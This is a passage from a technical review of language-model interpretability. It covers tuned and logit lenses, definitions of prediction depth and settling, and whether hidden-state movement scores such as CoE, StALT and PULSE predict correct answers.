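$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,q_\ell)\big],\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the token that comes next in the text. If the model wrongly answers "Istanbul" when asked for the capital of Turkey, the lens is trained to predict "Istanbul" too. This removes the incentive to learn facts that the model doesn't use, a problem that can affect probes trained on correct answers.

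Belrose and colleagues started each $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards. Reusing the model's output matrix keeps the lens fairly small. For Llama-3.1-8B, each correction would need about 17 million parameters, while a new output matrix for each layer would need about 525 million.

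The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better across the models tested. Its corrections also transferred from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. The transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than one trained on Vicuna, and no worse on a set of assistant conversations.

To check whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, the researchers searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the lens. They then erased each direction from the model's hidden states, by setting it to its average value, and measured the change in the model's output. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

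The tuned lens is trained to guess well even when the hidden state contains little information, and the best uninformed guess is a frequent token. This probably partly explains why Gupta and colleagues found that ten very common tokens made up most of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B. A common final prediction such as "the" can therefore appear settled at layer 1 by default. The lens's trained correction may also extract an answer several layers before the model's own output matrix could, so the tuned lens estimates when a linear correction can make the answer readable. In a small Mamba model, even the tuned lens returned the input tokens in early layers.

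The choice of lens can reverse a result. Belrose and colleagues measured the layer at which Pythia 12B's answer to each multiple-choice question settled. They used 143 saved versions of the model to find when in training it had fixed that answer, and compared the two. They expected a positive correlation, with answers learned later in training settling at later layers.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
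|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 |

The tuned lens gave a positive correlation on all eleven tasks reported, and a higher one than the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the logit lens would have led to the opposite conclusion. The higher correlations show that the tuned lens is the safer default where a trained lens is available, but they don't prove that it finds the true settling layer, since there is no independent record of that layer.

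Both lenses remain in use. Hu applies the logit lens to six recent open models. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) train tuned lenses for three models that answer questions about images. They find that the layerwise scores for "yes" and "no" retain information about the image that the question didn't ask for, so a change in these scores can reflect something other than progress towards the answer.

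### Prediction depth and saturation

The simplest settling rule looks only at the top token. Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same through the final layer:

$$\text{depth} = \min\{\ell : \text{top}(p_j) = \text{top}(p_L)\ \text{for all } j \ge \ell\}$$

In the Polish example, GPT-2 Medium's prediction settles at layer 19, where "Warsaw" becomes the top prediction and stays there. Belrose and colleagues adapted this measure from research on image classifiers. Researchers who study language models often call the same event saturation. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) takes the term from a 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues.

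The published definitions differ in small ways that affect the results. Lioubashevski and colleagues count saturation only if it happens before the final layer, whereas prediction depth equals $L$ when the top token changes at the last step. The Lioubashevski formula constrains only the layers after the saturation layer, so a literal implementation can place saturation one layer too early. Hu numbers layers from 0 and divides by $L-1$, so the 21st of the 24 layers in gpt-oss-20B has a relative depth of 20/23, or 0.87.

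That value is also the median for gpt-oss-20B. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. These results come from the logit lens, so some of the lateness may be due to its bias. Lioubashevski and colleagues analyse only tokens that saturate within the first 85% of layers, a filter that would remove at least half of the tokens from gpt-oss-20B.

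Hu found that the entropy of the lens distribution first rises with depth and then falls around the middle layers, before the top token becomes permanent. The lens can therefore assign a fairly high probability to a token that a later layer replaces, so a concentrated distribution doesn't show that the prediction has settled.

Computation continues after the top token settles. In GPT-2 XL, Lioubashevski and colleagues found that the second-ranked token tends to become fixed after the first, the third after the second, and so on. They interpret this as a series of separate tasks, one for each rank. The same order tended to appear, up to the fourth token, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, so the order alone isn't evidence of learning.

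Some of that order follows from how ranks work. Second place can settle before first place only if one token stays second while two others exchange the lead. More often, the new leader comes from second place or the old leader drops into it, and either event changes second place too. This can't explain all of the result, because Lioubashevski and colleagues' statistical test counted ties as disagreements, but it may explain why random weights produce a similar pattern.

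Prediction depth refers to the most probable token. Greedy decoding always outputs that token, but sampling may select a different one, in which case the prediction depth describes a token that was not output.

### Settling by divergence

The top token can change after a tiny shift in probability and stay the same after a large one. A divergence compares the whole distribution at each layer with the final distribution, and the settling depth is the layer at which this divergence falls to a chosen threshold.

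KL divergence is one option, usually as $D_{\text{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell)$. It has no upper limit, and nostalgebraist had to cut off the colour scale of some plots at 30. It also changes when the two distributions are swapped, so it isn't a distance. nostalgebraist's post originally described a large jump between the embedding and the first layer, followed by a smooth approach to the output. A reader pointed out that this description treats the divergences as distances along a path. The jump was far smaller when measured from the input instead of the output.

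The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids some of these problems. It compares each distribution with their average $m = \tfrac12(p_\ell + p_L)$:

$$\text{JSD}(p_\ell, p_L) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_\ell\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and bounded, but its maximum depends on the base of the logarithm. The maximum is 1 bit with base 2 and $\ln 2$ nats, or about 0.693, with the natural logarithm. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore half the maximum in bits but 72% of the maximum in nats.

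With $d_\ell$ for the divergence at layer $\ell$ and $\tau$ for the threshold, there are two ways to define the settling depth:

$$\text{first crossing} = \min\{\ell : d_\ell \le \tau\}$$

$$\text{permanent settling} = \min\{\ell : d_j \le \tau\ \text{for all } j \ge \ell\}$$

The two agree if the divergence never rises back above the threshold. Belrose and colleagues report that predictions tend to converge smoothly, improving at each successive layer, but an average over millions of tokens can improve smoothly even while predictions for individual tokens fluctuate between layers. Whether the two agree matters for any score that uses settling layers, such as the deep-thinking ratio, which is based on the share of tokens that settle late.

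### A ten-layer example

Suppose a ten-layer model produces the following readings for one token. The divergence is Jensen–Shannon in bits, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Layer | Divergence from final | At or below 0.5? | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | no | the |
| 2 | 0.8 | no | the |
| 3 | 0.45 | yes | Warsaw |
| 4 | 0.7 | no | Poland |
| 5 | 0.6 | no | Poland |
| 6 | 0.6 | no | Poland |
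| 7 | 0.55 | no | Poland |
| 8 | 0.55 | no | Warsaw |
| 9 | 0.3 | yes | Warsaw |
| 10 | 0 | yes | Warsaw |

The divergence first falls below the threshold at layer 3, but it rises back above it at layer 4 and stays there through layer 8. It settles permanently at layer 9. The top token stays fixed from layer 8, so the prediction depth is 8. Using reasonable definitions, one researcher could report that this token settled in the first third of the network and another that it settled just before the end.

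Changing the unit without changing the threshold has a similar effect. Converting the divergences to nats multiplies them by 0.693, so the 0.7 at layer 4 becomes 0.485. Every value from layer 3 onwards is then below 0.5, and permanent settling moves from layer 9 to layer 3. If the divergences stay in bits, raising the threshold slightly, from 0.5 to 0.65, moves permanent settling to layer 5 but leaves the first crossing at layer 3.

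The top token can settle before the distribution does. Suppose the final distribution gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9, while an intermediate layer gives it 0.2 and spreads the rest thinly over tokens that have almost no probability at the end. "Warsaw" ranks first in both, but the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.62 bits. The distribution can also come close to its final form before the top token settles. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 at one layer and 0.49 and 0.51 at the end, the top token changes even though the divergence is only about 0.0003 bits.

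All of these measures use the final distribution as their reference, so the divergence at the last layer is always zero. Every prediction, including a wrong one, therefore settles by layer $L$ at the latest. A program that stops the computation early can't use these measures directly, because it doesn't yet have the final distribution. Lioubashevski and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate from a single hidden state how many of the top-ranked tokens had already settled. In GPT-2 XL, it was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

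### How far a state must move to change the prediction

The magnitude of a step between layers limits what can happen to the top token. Let $n$ be the normalised hidden state, $\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the rows of the output matrix for the top token $a$ and a rival $b$. Each logit is the dot product of a row with $n$, so the margin between the two tokens is

$$m = (w_a - w_b)\cdot n$$

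If the next layer moves the normalised state by $\delta$, the new margin is $m + (w_a - w_b)\cdot\delta$. The rival draws level only if the second term is at least as negative as $m$ is positive. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so this requires

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{m}{\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert}$$

The state has to move at least 2 to close a margin of 3 when the difference vector has length 1.5. A move of exactly 2 is enough only if it points directly against $w_a - w_b$. At 60 degrees from that direction, only half of the movement counts, so the state has to move 4. A move at right angles to $w_a - w_b$ leaves the margin at 3, but it can still let a third token overtake the top one, so the top token is safe only if the condition holds for every rival. A rival further behind in score can need a smaller move to draw level than the closest one does. For example,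 a token that trails by 4 needs a move of only 0.8 if its difference vector has length 5.

For models that use RMSNorm, the condition can be restated as an angle. If the learned weights of the final normalisation are multiplied into the output vectors instead of the state, every normalised state has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the state. This length is 64 for Llama-3.1-8B. Two states of length 64 are 2 apart when the angle between them is about 1.8 degrees, so in the example the rival can't overtake if the state turns by less than this.

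Pandey and colleagues measured turns many times larger between layers of GPT-2, although they averaged the states over tokens. When a turn is that large, its direction matters more than its size. Most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any given direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random move typically has only about 1/64 of its length along $w_a - w_b$, so it would have to be about 128 long to close a margin of 3.

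The size of the change in the raw hidden state is even less informative here, because it includes changes in length, which the final normalisation removes. Small movement in the normalised state can therefore guarantee that a prediction stays the same, but large movement doesn't show that it changed.

The guarantee applies to the logit lens, which reads every layer with the same matrix. Under a tuned lens, $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ differ between layers, so the top token can change even if the hidden state doesn't. The relevant $\delta$ is then the difference between the two corrected and normalised states. The condition also doesn't cover a disturbance added at an early layer, since later layers may enlarge it before it reaches the output.

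### Does a state that approaches its final direction settle the prediction?

In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) prove, under strong assumptions, that the final prediction becomes more probable as a hidden state moves closer to its final direction. They measure the cosine similarity between each intermediate state and the last one, after subtracting the average state over all examples, and derive two results.

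According to the first theorem, the similarity to the last state rises at every layer if training has produced a geodesic path, which in the proof means a straight line from the first hidden state to the last. The printed proof contains an algebraic slip in a derivative, but the conclusion is sound because a point that moves straight towards a target always reduces its angle to the target, as seen from the origin, unless that angle started at 0 or 180 degrees.

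The second theorem states that if the similarity rises from one layer to the next, so does the probability of the correct class. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern in classifiers near the end of training. The last hidden states of all examples in a class become nearly identical, and they point the same way as that class's output vector. The output vectors of different classes also spread out as evenly as possible. The proof then takes three steps:

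1. A state that turns towards its final direction also turns towards the output vector of its class $k$. If the state keeps the same length, the logit of class $k$ rises by some amount $\delta_k$.
2. Because the output vectors are evenly spread over $K$ classes, every other logit falls by $\delta_k/(K-1)$.
3. One logit has risen and all the others have fallen, so softmax gives class $k$ a higher probability.

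Under these assumptions, class $k$ gains the same margin over every other class at each layer. Once it ranks first, it stays first, which would explain saturation.

Language models violate most of the assumptions. The paths that Aubry and colleagues measured are far from straight. An even spread of $K$ output vectors needs at least $K-1$ dimensions, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 31 times as many tokens as dimensions. Neural collapse would also require all contexts with the same next token to end in almost the same state, even though those contexts differ in their other plausible continuations. The assumption of equal length is less of a problem, because the final normalisation makes the lengths roughly equal.

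Without an even spread, a state can become more similar to the final state while its prediction gets worse. Suppose states have two entries and the margin of token $a$ over token $b$ is the first entry. The final state is (0.1, 0.995), so $a$ wins narrowly. An earlier state of (0.5, 0.866) has a similarity of 0.91 to the final state, and $a$ leads there by 0.5. If the next state is (−0.1, 0.995), the similarity rises to 0.98, but the top token changes to $b$, which is wrong.

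Jiang and colleagues experimented mainly on image classifiers. In DeiT-S, a small image model, each layer's accuracy closely followed its similarity to the last layer, and higher similarity went with more early saturation. They note that the straight-line assumption may not hold exactly and that some examples may not show a steady rise. They also show saturation in two large language models, both from the Llama 3 family, on one prompt, which confirms that it occurs but doesn't test the theorem.

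Jiang and colleagues' other main experiment shows that the layer at which a prediction settles also depends on how the model was trained. Ordinary training rewards only the last layer's prediction. They applied the same output matrix to every layer during training and rewarded correct predictions at each one, with more weight on later layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an ordinarily trained 12-layer model kept improving until layer 12, while the model trained with their method levelled off at about layer 7. Both models had the same number of layers and were tested on the same images, so a difference in settling depth alone doesn't show that the task was easier for one of them.

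## Whether the size and angle of movement predict correct answers

In the first large test, representations moved in larger relative steps between layers and turned through smaller relative angles when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. Scores based on this difference predicted correctness moderately well. In later experiments on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the same scores often performed worse than chance. Step size carries information about correctness, but larger steps are associated with correct answers in some models and incorrect answers in others.

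### The Chain-of-Embedding experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their CoE scores on seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, five with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two with 70 or 72 billion. The models answered questions from six datasets in four domains:

- mathematics: GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems)
- reasoning: CommonsenseQA and TheoremQA (university-level problems that apply a theorem)
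- knowledge: MMLU, with questions from 57 subjects
- understanding: Belebele, a reading comprehension test

The prompts asked for step-by-step working, and an answer counted as correct if its final result matched the reference exactly. The researchers compared CoE with ten label-free baselines. Five of them calculate confidence from the output probabilities of a single answer. One asks the model whether its own answer is true. The other four need several runs, for example with five slightly altered prompts whose answers are then compared. This table gives the AUROC, averaged over the seven models:

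| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 (entropy) |
| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 (entropy) |
| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.561 (altered prompts) |
| Understanding | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.593 (EigenScore) |

EigenScore also uses hidden states, but it measures how much they vary between several sampled answers at one middle layer.

The better of the two CoE scores beat the best of the ten baselines in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and domain. Picking winners afterwards is unlikely to explain this lead, since there were ten baselines to pick from and only two CoE scores. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.83 percentage points in mathematics, but this is the gap to the altered-prompts baseline. The gain over entropy, the strongest baseline in mathematics, is 9.14 points. Answer length was not among the ten baselines.

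An AUROC of 0.75 still leaves many errors undetected. At a cut-off that accepts 95% of correct answers, CoE-C also accepts, on average, 73% of incorrect answers in mathematics and 85% on knowledge questions. Results in mathematics were better for the largest model, Qwen2-72B, where CoE-C reached an AUROC of 0.84 and accepted 53% of incorrect answers at the 95% cut-off.

Scores also differ between datasets in ways the averages don't show. For Llama3-8B, CoE-C scored 0.605 on TheoremQA but averaged 0.559 across the reasoning domain. If that average is the unweighted mean of the two datasets, as it is in mathematics, CoE-C scored about 0.51 on CommonsenseQA, which is close to chance.

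### How far the two groups overlap

Wang and colleagues plotted the average relative step and angle of each answer from one model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and stated that the distributions for correct and incorrect answers "do not overlap" in any domain. If the distributions were separate, with larger steps and smaller angles for correct answers, a score that adds the steps and subtracts the angles should have an AUROC near 1. But the better CoE score for this model reached 0.77 in mathematics, 0.72 in understanding, 0.67 in reasoning and 0.63 in knowledge.

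The experiments support a difference between the groups' averages, but these values imply a large overlap. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal width, the two curves would share about 61% of their area at an AUROC of 0.77 and about 81% at 0.63. The plots may look cleaner because they show smoothed densities instead of individual answers. However, the stated smoothing width is 1, while a path with a detour ratio of 4 through 28 layers has an average relative step of only 4/28, or 0.14. Smoothing that wide would blur the groups together, so a visible gap would require rescaled features or contours drawn only around the densest part of each group.

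### The analogy with fast and slow thinking

The idea behind the CoE scores comes from psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if correct human answers tend to follow longer and more deliberate paths, correct model answers might too. Correct answers do have larger relative steps, which fits this expectation.

The angles fit the analogy less well. Under the analogy, incorrect answers should take the direct route, but their paths turned more than those of correct answers, which the researchers interpret as instability. An incorrect path can therefore count as either too direct or too unsteady, depending on the measure. Speed also has no counterpart in the model, because every token passes through the same number of layers whether the answer is right or wrong, so a longer path has larger steps rather than more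 steps.

Shorter vectors could explain the larger angles in incorrect answers without any reference to thinking. In two-dimensional plots of the average paths, the intermediate states of incorrect answers lay closer to the origin, where a step of the same size produces a larger angle. For example, moving from (10,0) to (10,5) turns a state by 27 degrees, while moving from (5,0) to (5,5) turns it by 45 degrees. Averaging over more tokens tends to shorten the vectors, so the larger angles could come partly from longer answers.

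### Size or angle

To find out which feature matters, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with steps alone and angles alone on four of the smaller models. A combined score beat both single features in 14 of 16 model-domain pairs, but often by very little. In every domain, angles alone came within 0.01 of CoE-R for Llama3-8B, and steps alone came within 0.01 of CoE-C for Qwen2-7B. The Qwen2-7B result is less surprising because CoE-C doesn't change when all angles increase by the same amount.

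The more useful feature also varied between models. Steps alone scored 0.71 on understanding questions for Qwen2-7B but 0.47 for Llama2-7B, where CoE-R reached 0.61.

CoE-R failed on Qwen1.5-7B, scoring 0.384 in mathematics, while the step feature alone scored 0.749 and CoE-C scored 0.772. CoE-R is the step feature minus the angle feature, so the angle feature must have outweighed the step feature and ranked the answers in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to abnormal values. These probably came from a very small angle between the embedding and the last state, because CoE-R divides by that angle. Reversing the score would have raised the result to 0.616, but a user without labelled answers could not have known to reverse it.

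### Adding movement between tokens

Averaging over the whole answer removes any pattern that lasts for only a few tokens. Furuya and Tanimura instead keep the tokens separate and measure two distances for each token $t$ and layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell]=\lVert h_t^\ell-h_{t-1}^\ell\rVert,\qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell]=\lVert h_t^\ell-h_t^{\ell-1}\rVert$$

The first is a token-wise step, from the previous token to the current one at the same layer. The second is the magnitude change between layers for one token. Their score, called StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), averages the token-wise steps and uses the layerwise steps as weights:

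$$W[t,\ell]=\frac{e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell]/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,k]/\tau}},\qquad \text{StALT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}W[t,\ell]\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell]$$

The parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the layer with the largest step. With the default $\tau = 1$, if a token has steps of 10, 12 and 20 between layers, the exponential gives the third layer 99.96% of the weight. The token's score is then almost exactly the distance its state moved from the previous token at that layer.

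The Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b behave like this example. Changing $\tau$ from nearly 0 to 5 left the AUROC the same to four decimal places on both datasets tested, so in practice StALT selects one layer per token.

Which layer is selected matters because steps tend to be larger in later layers, and the Transformers library, which Furuya and Tanimura use to extract the states, can add an artificial jump at the last one. If the last layer is selected for nearly every token, StALT is just the distance between successive final states. Counting how often each layer is selected would show whether this happens.

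Selecting a layer helped most of the models. Weighting all layers equally lowered the AUROC on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, from 0.78 to 0.72 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.74 to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B, but left it at 0.69 for Qwen3-4B. Using token-wise steps to weight the layerwise ones, instead of the reverse, gave an AUROC of only 0.35 to 0.40 for these three models.

### StALT, CoE and the number of tokens

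Furuya and Tanimura tested StALT on five reasoning models and two others, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the models could write up to 16,384 tokens, eight times the limit in the CoE experiments. The comparison included CoE and a very simple score that ranks shorter answers higher. These are the AUROCs on MATH-500, averaged over five runs:

| Model | StALT | Fewer tokens | CoE-R | CoE-C |
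|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The CoE results for the two non-reasoning models roughly match the earlier ones. In four of the five reasoning models, however, both CoE scores performed worse than chance. For Qwen3-8B, using CoE-C to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer would select the incorrect one 71% of the time.

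StALT shows the opposite pattern, with good results on most reasoning models and values close to chance on the other two. Its results also vary by subject. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice version of MMLU, StALT scored 0.77 to 0.80 for the Qwen3 models in science, engineering and mathematics, and 0.68 to 0.70 in subjects such as history, law and psychology, where output entropy did as well or slightly better. The gap between correct and incorrect answers was much smaller in history and law than in mathematics and physics.

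Wrong solutions from these models tend to be longer, so the number of tokens is also a strong predictor of correctness. On MATH-500, token count matched or beat StALT for six of the seven models. StALT did better for the Qwen3 models on scientific questions, for example scoring 0.79 against token count's 0.74 for Qwen3-4B in the MMLU-Pro science group. For gpt-oss-20b in the same group, token count did much better than StALT, at 0.73 against 0.53.

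Furuya and Tanimura checked whether StALT merely measures answer length by grouping Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers by token count and calculating StALT's AUROC within each group. StALT still predicted correctness, which is evidence that it measures more than length. But the check covers only one model and one dataset, and answers within a group still differ in length. Predicting correctness from StALT and length together would show more directly how much StALT adds.

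Nearly all the signal came from the reasoning rather than the final answer. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, StALT scored 0.78 on the reasoning alone and 0.63 on the final answer alone. It scored 0.69 using only the first quarter of the tokens and 0.75 using the first half. This suggests a warning might be possible before the model finishes, although a program can't tell where the first quarter of an unfinished answer ends.

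Grouping solutions by length doesn't rule out another possible explanation for differences in token-wise steps. Each step compares the states of two different tokens, so it depends on which words and symbols are next to each other. If correct solutions contain more equations and incorrect ones more repeated sentences, the average step could differ for that reason alone.

### Is more movement better?

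Furuya and Tanimura also report unweighted averages of each kind of movement, which let readers compare directions between models. The next table shows their AUROCs on GSM8K. A value above 0.5 means that correct answers tend to have larger steps or, in the cosine columns, more similar directions. A value below 0.5 in a cosine column therefore means that correct answers tend to turn more.

| Model | Step between layers | Cosine between layers | Step between tokens | Cosine between tokens |
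|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Representations moved more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all five reasoning models, both between layers and between tokens, but less in the two other models. The difference in angles between layers also mostly reversed between the two groups. Correct answers had smaller angles in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in agreement with Wang and colleagues, but larger angles in the Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b.

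Furuya and Tanimura conclude from the cosine's low AUROCs that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction. But an AUROC of 0.17 is as far from chance as one of 0.83. With its sign reversed, the cosine between tokens would score 0.81 to 0.84 for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, the same range as StALT. On MATH-500 it would reach only 0.64 to 0.67, so the evidence for size is stronger there.

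A sign error can also affect a familiar baseline. For the three Qwen3 models on MATH-500, the perplexity score in the same study has AUROCs of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.40, while the entropy score has 0.65, 0.64 and 0.60. Both scores are supposed to be high when the model is confident, yet their AUROCs add up to 1 for each model, as they would if one score ranked the answers in the reverse order of the other. The perplexity score was probably calculated with the wrong sign.

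The order of averaging can reverse the sign of the relationship between movement and correctness within a single model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, the average layerwise step of individual tokens scored 0.35, so correct answers moved less. CoE-C, which first averages the hidden states over all tokens, scored 0.64 on the same answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 0.34 and 0.72, respectively.

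Answer length could cause such a reversal. Correct answers in both models tended to be shorter, and averaging over fewer tokens cancels out less of the tokens' movement. But length can't fully explain the results, because correct answers were also shorter in the Qwen3 models, where CoE-C fell below chance.

More movement does not indicate a better model either. When Furuya and Tanimura trained Qwen3-4B further on worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy on those problems rose slightly while its StALT score fell steadily. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, StALT was highest with the model's thinking mode off, even though turning it on raised accuracy considerably. Anyone who updates a model or changes its settings would therefore need to recheck the cut-off, and anyone who uses a new model would need to check the sign as well.

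### Learning the pattern from labelled answers

A trained classifier can learn the sign from examples, separately for each layer, but what it learns may not hold for other kinds of question. Wang and colleagues compared CoE with ITI and MIND, two detectors of factual errors that use internal activations. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that ITI had been trained on, ITI scored 0.83 for Llama3-8B and CoE-C scored 0.75. On three sets of mathematics and theorem problems, ITI and MIND scored between 0.44 and 0.51, while the CoE scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.75. The trained detectors were at a disadvantage on these problems because neither had been trained on calculation errors, but the results show how poorly a classifier can transfer.

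Movement may not be the best input for a classifier. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* ranks the components' updates as the most informative signal, followed by hidden states, token probabilities and the meanings of the sampled answers. In its example, a small model gives the same wrong answer to a mathematics question several times, so the meanings suggest certainty while the hidden state still shows uncertainty. A list of step sizes and angles discards almost all of the information in the updates and hidden states. A classifier with the complete hidden states has more information to use, but can also more easily learn features specific to its training questions.

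Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, provide a test of this trade-off. Their method, PULSE, looks for factual errors in single steps of a model's medical reasoning. It averages the hidden states over the tokens of a step and then computes two sequences across the middle and later layers:

$$\hat{A}_\ell=\frac{A(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{A(h_s,h_e)},\qquad \hat{M}_\ell=\frac{\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_e-h_s\rVert}$$

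Here $A$ is the angle between two states, and $s$ and $e$ are the first and last layers used. PULSE uses the same relative angles and steps as CoE-R, but passes them to a small neural network as a list instead of adding them up. For Qwen2.5-7B, with layers 7 to 25, the list has 36 numbers.

GPT was given the correct answer to each question and labelled the reasoning steps as right or wrong. Two graduate students then checked every chain of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, and those for 100 correctly answered questions. Most of the training questions came from medical entrance exams. The researchers tested the classifier on new questions of that type and, without retraining, on biology questions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps. ReProbe is a classifier that uses the hidden states of all layers.

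| Questions and model | Entropy | CoE-C | ReProbe | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.626 | 0.656 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.545 | 0.602 | 0.743 | 0.753 |
| Biology, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.470 | 0.644 | 0.679 | 0.727 |
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.592 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.793 |

On medical questions, PULSE was at most 0.01 better than ReProbe, which only weakly supports the claim that the order of the layers adds information. On biology questions, PULSE was about 0.05 better with both models. Discarding most of the hidden state seems to do little harm on familiar questions and to help on unfamiliar ones, at least for these two models and two closely related subjects.

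On biology questions with Qwen2.5-7B, the size and angle of movement predicted correct answers better together (0.727) than size alone (0.657) or angle alone (0.687). The choice of layers mattered less. Validation scores ranged from 0.730 for the late layers to 0.759 for the chosen range, and using all layers scored 0.756.

Zhao and colleagues describe wrong reasoning steps as more volatile between layers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the CoE finding that correct answers have larger relative steps between layers. The evidence for volatility is a two-dimensional plot of the paths, and larger angles alone could make the paths look volatile. The difference remained visible when the researchers compared reasoning steps of similar length and layout. PULSE's AUROC doesn't show whether larger steps indicate correctness or error, because a neural network can associate a large step with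 error at one layer and with correctness at another. The two findings also use different labels, one for reasoning steps and the other for final answers, and a chain of reasoning can contain a false statement and still end in the right answer.

Furuya and Tanimura mention two other methods that learn from movement in past solutions. CLUE groups changes in hidden states from earlier successful and failed solutions and compares changes from new solutions with those groups. STEP trains a scorer for individual reasoning steps and stops unpromising solutions early.

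PULSE, a moderately accurate detector, can also be used to decide when a model should look up information. When it flags a step, the system retrieves relevant medical statements and has the model rewrite the step. On difficult clinical cases from the medical journal JAMA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 50.3% correctly without lookups and 53.9% with a lookup at every step (4.4 per question). It reached 58.6% with 2.7 lookups when PULSE flagged the steps, and 56.2% with 3.1 lookups when ReProbe did. On the medical entrance exams, however, a lookup at every step gave 85.3%, more than either version of PULSE (77.0% and 81.7%). GPT-5.1 had prepared the statements for each set of questions in advance, so the comparison between flagging methods is more informative than the size of the gain over no lookups.

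## Whether the settling layer predicts correct answers

Two studies found opposite relationships between the layer at which predictions settle and correctness. In one, models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and wrong answers settled slightly later than right ones. In the other, models wrote long solutions to mathematical and scientific problems, and responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be correct. The studies measured different tokens and used different models, lenses and settling rules, so their results may not conflict.

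### A single answer letter

In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested whether models process an answer differently when they lack the knowledge to get it right. They used five models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families and eleven multiple-choice datasets. At each layer, they applied a tuned lens, kept only the logits of the answer letters and converted those into probabilities, so that common words such as "the" couldn't obscure how the options compared.

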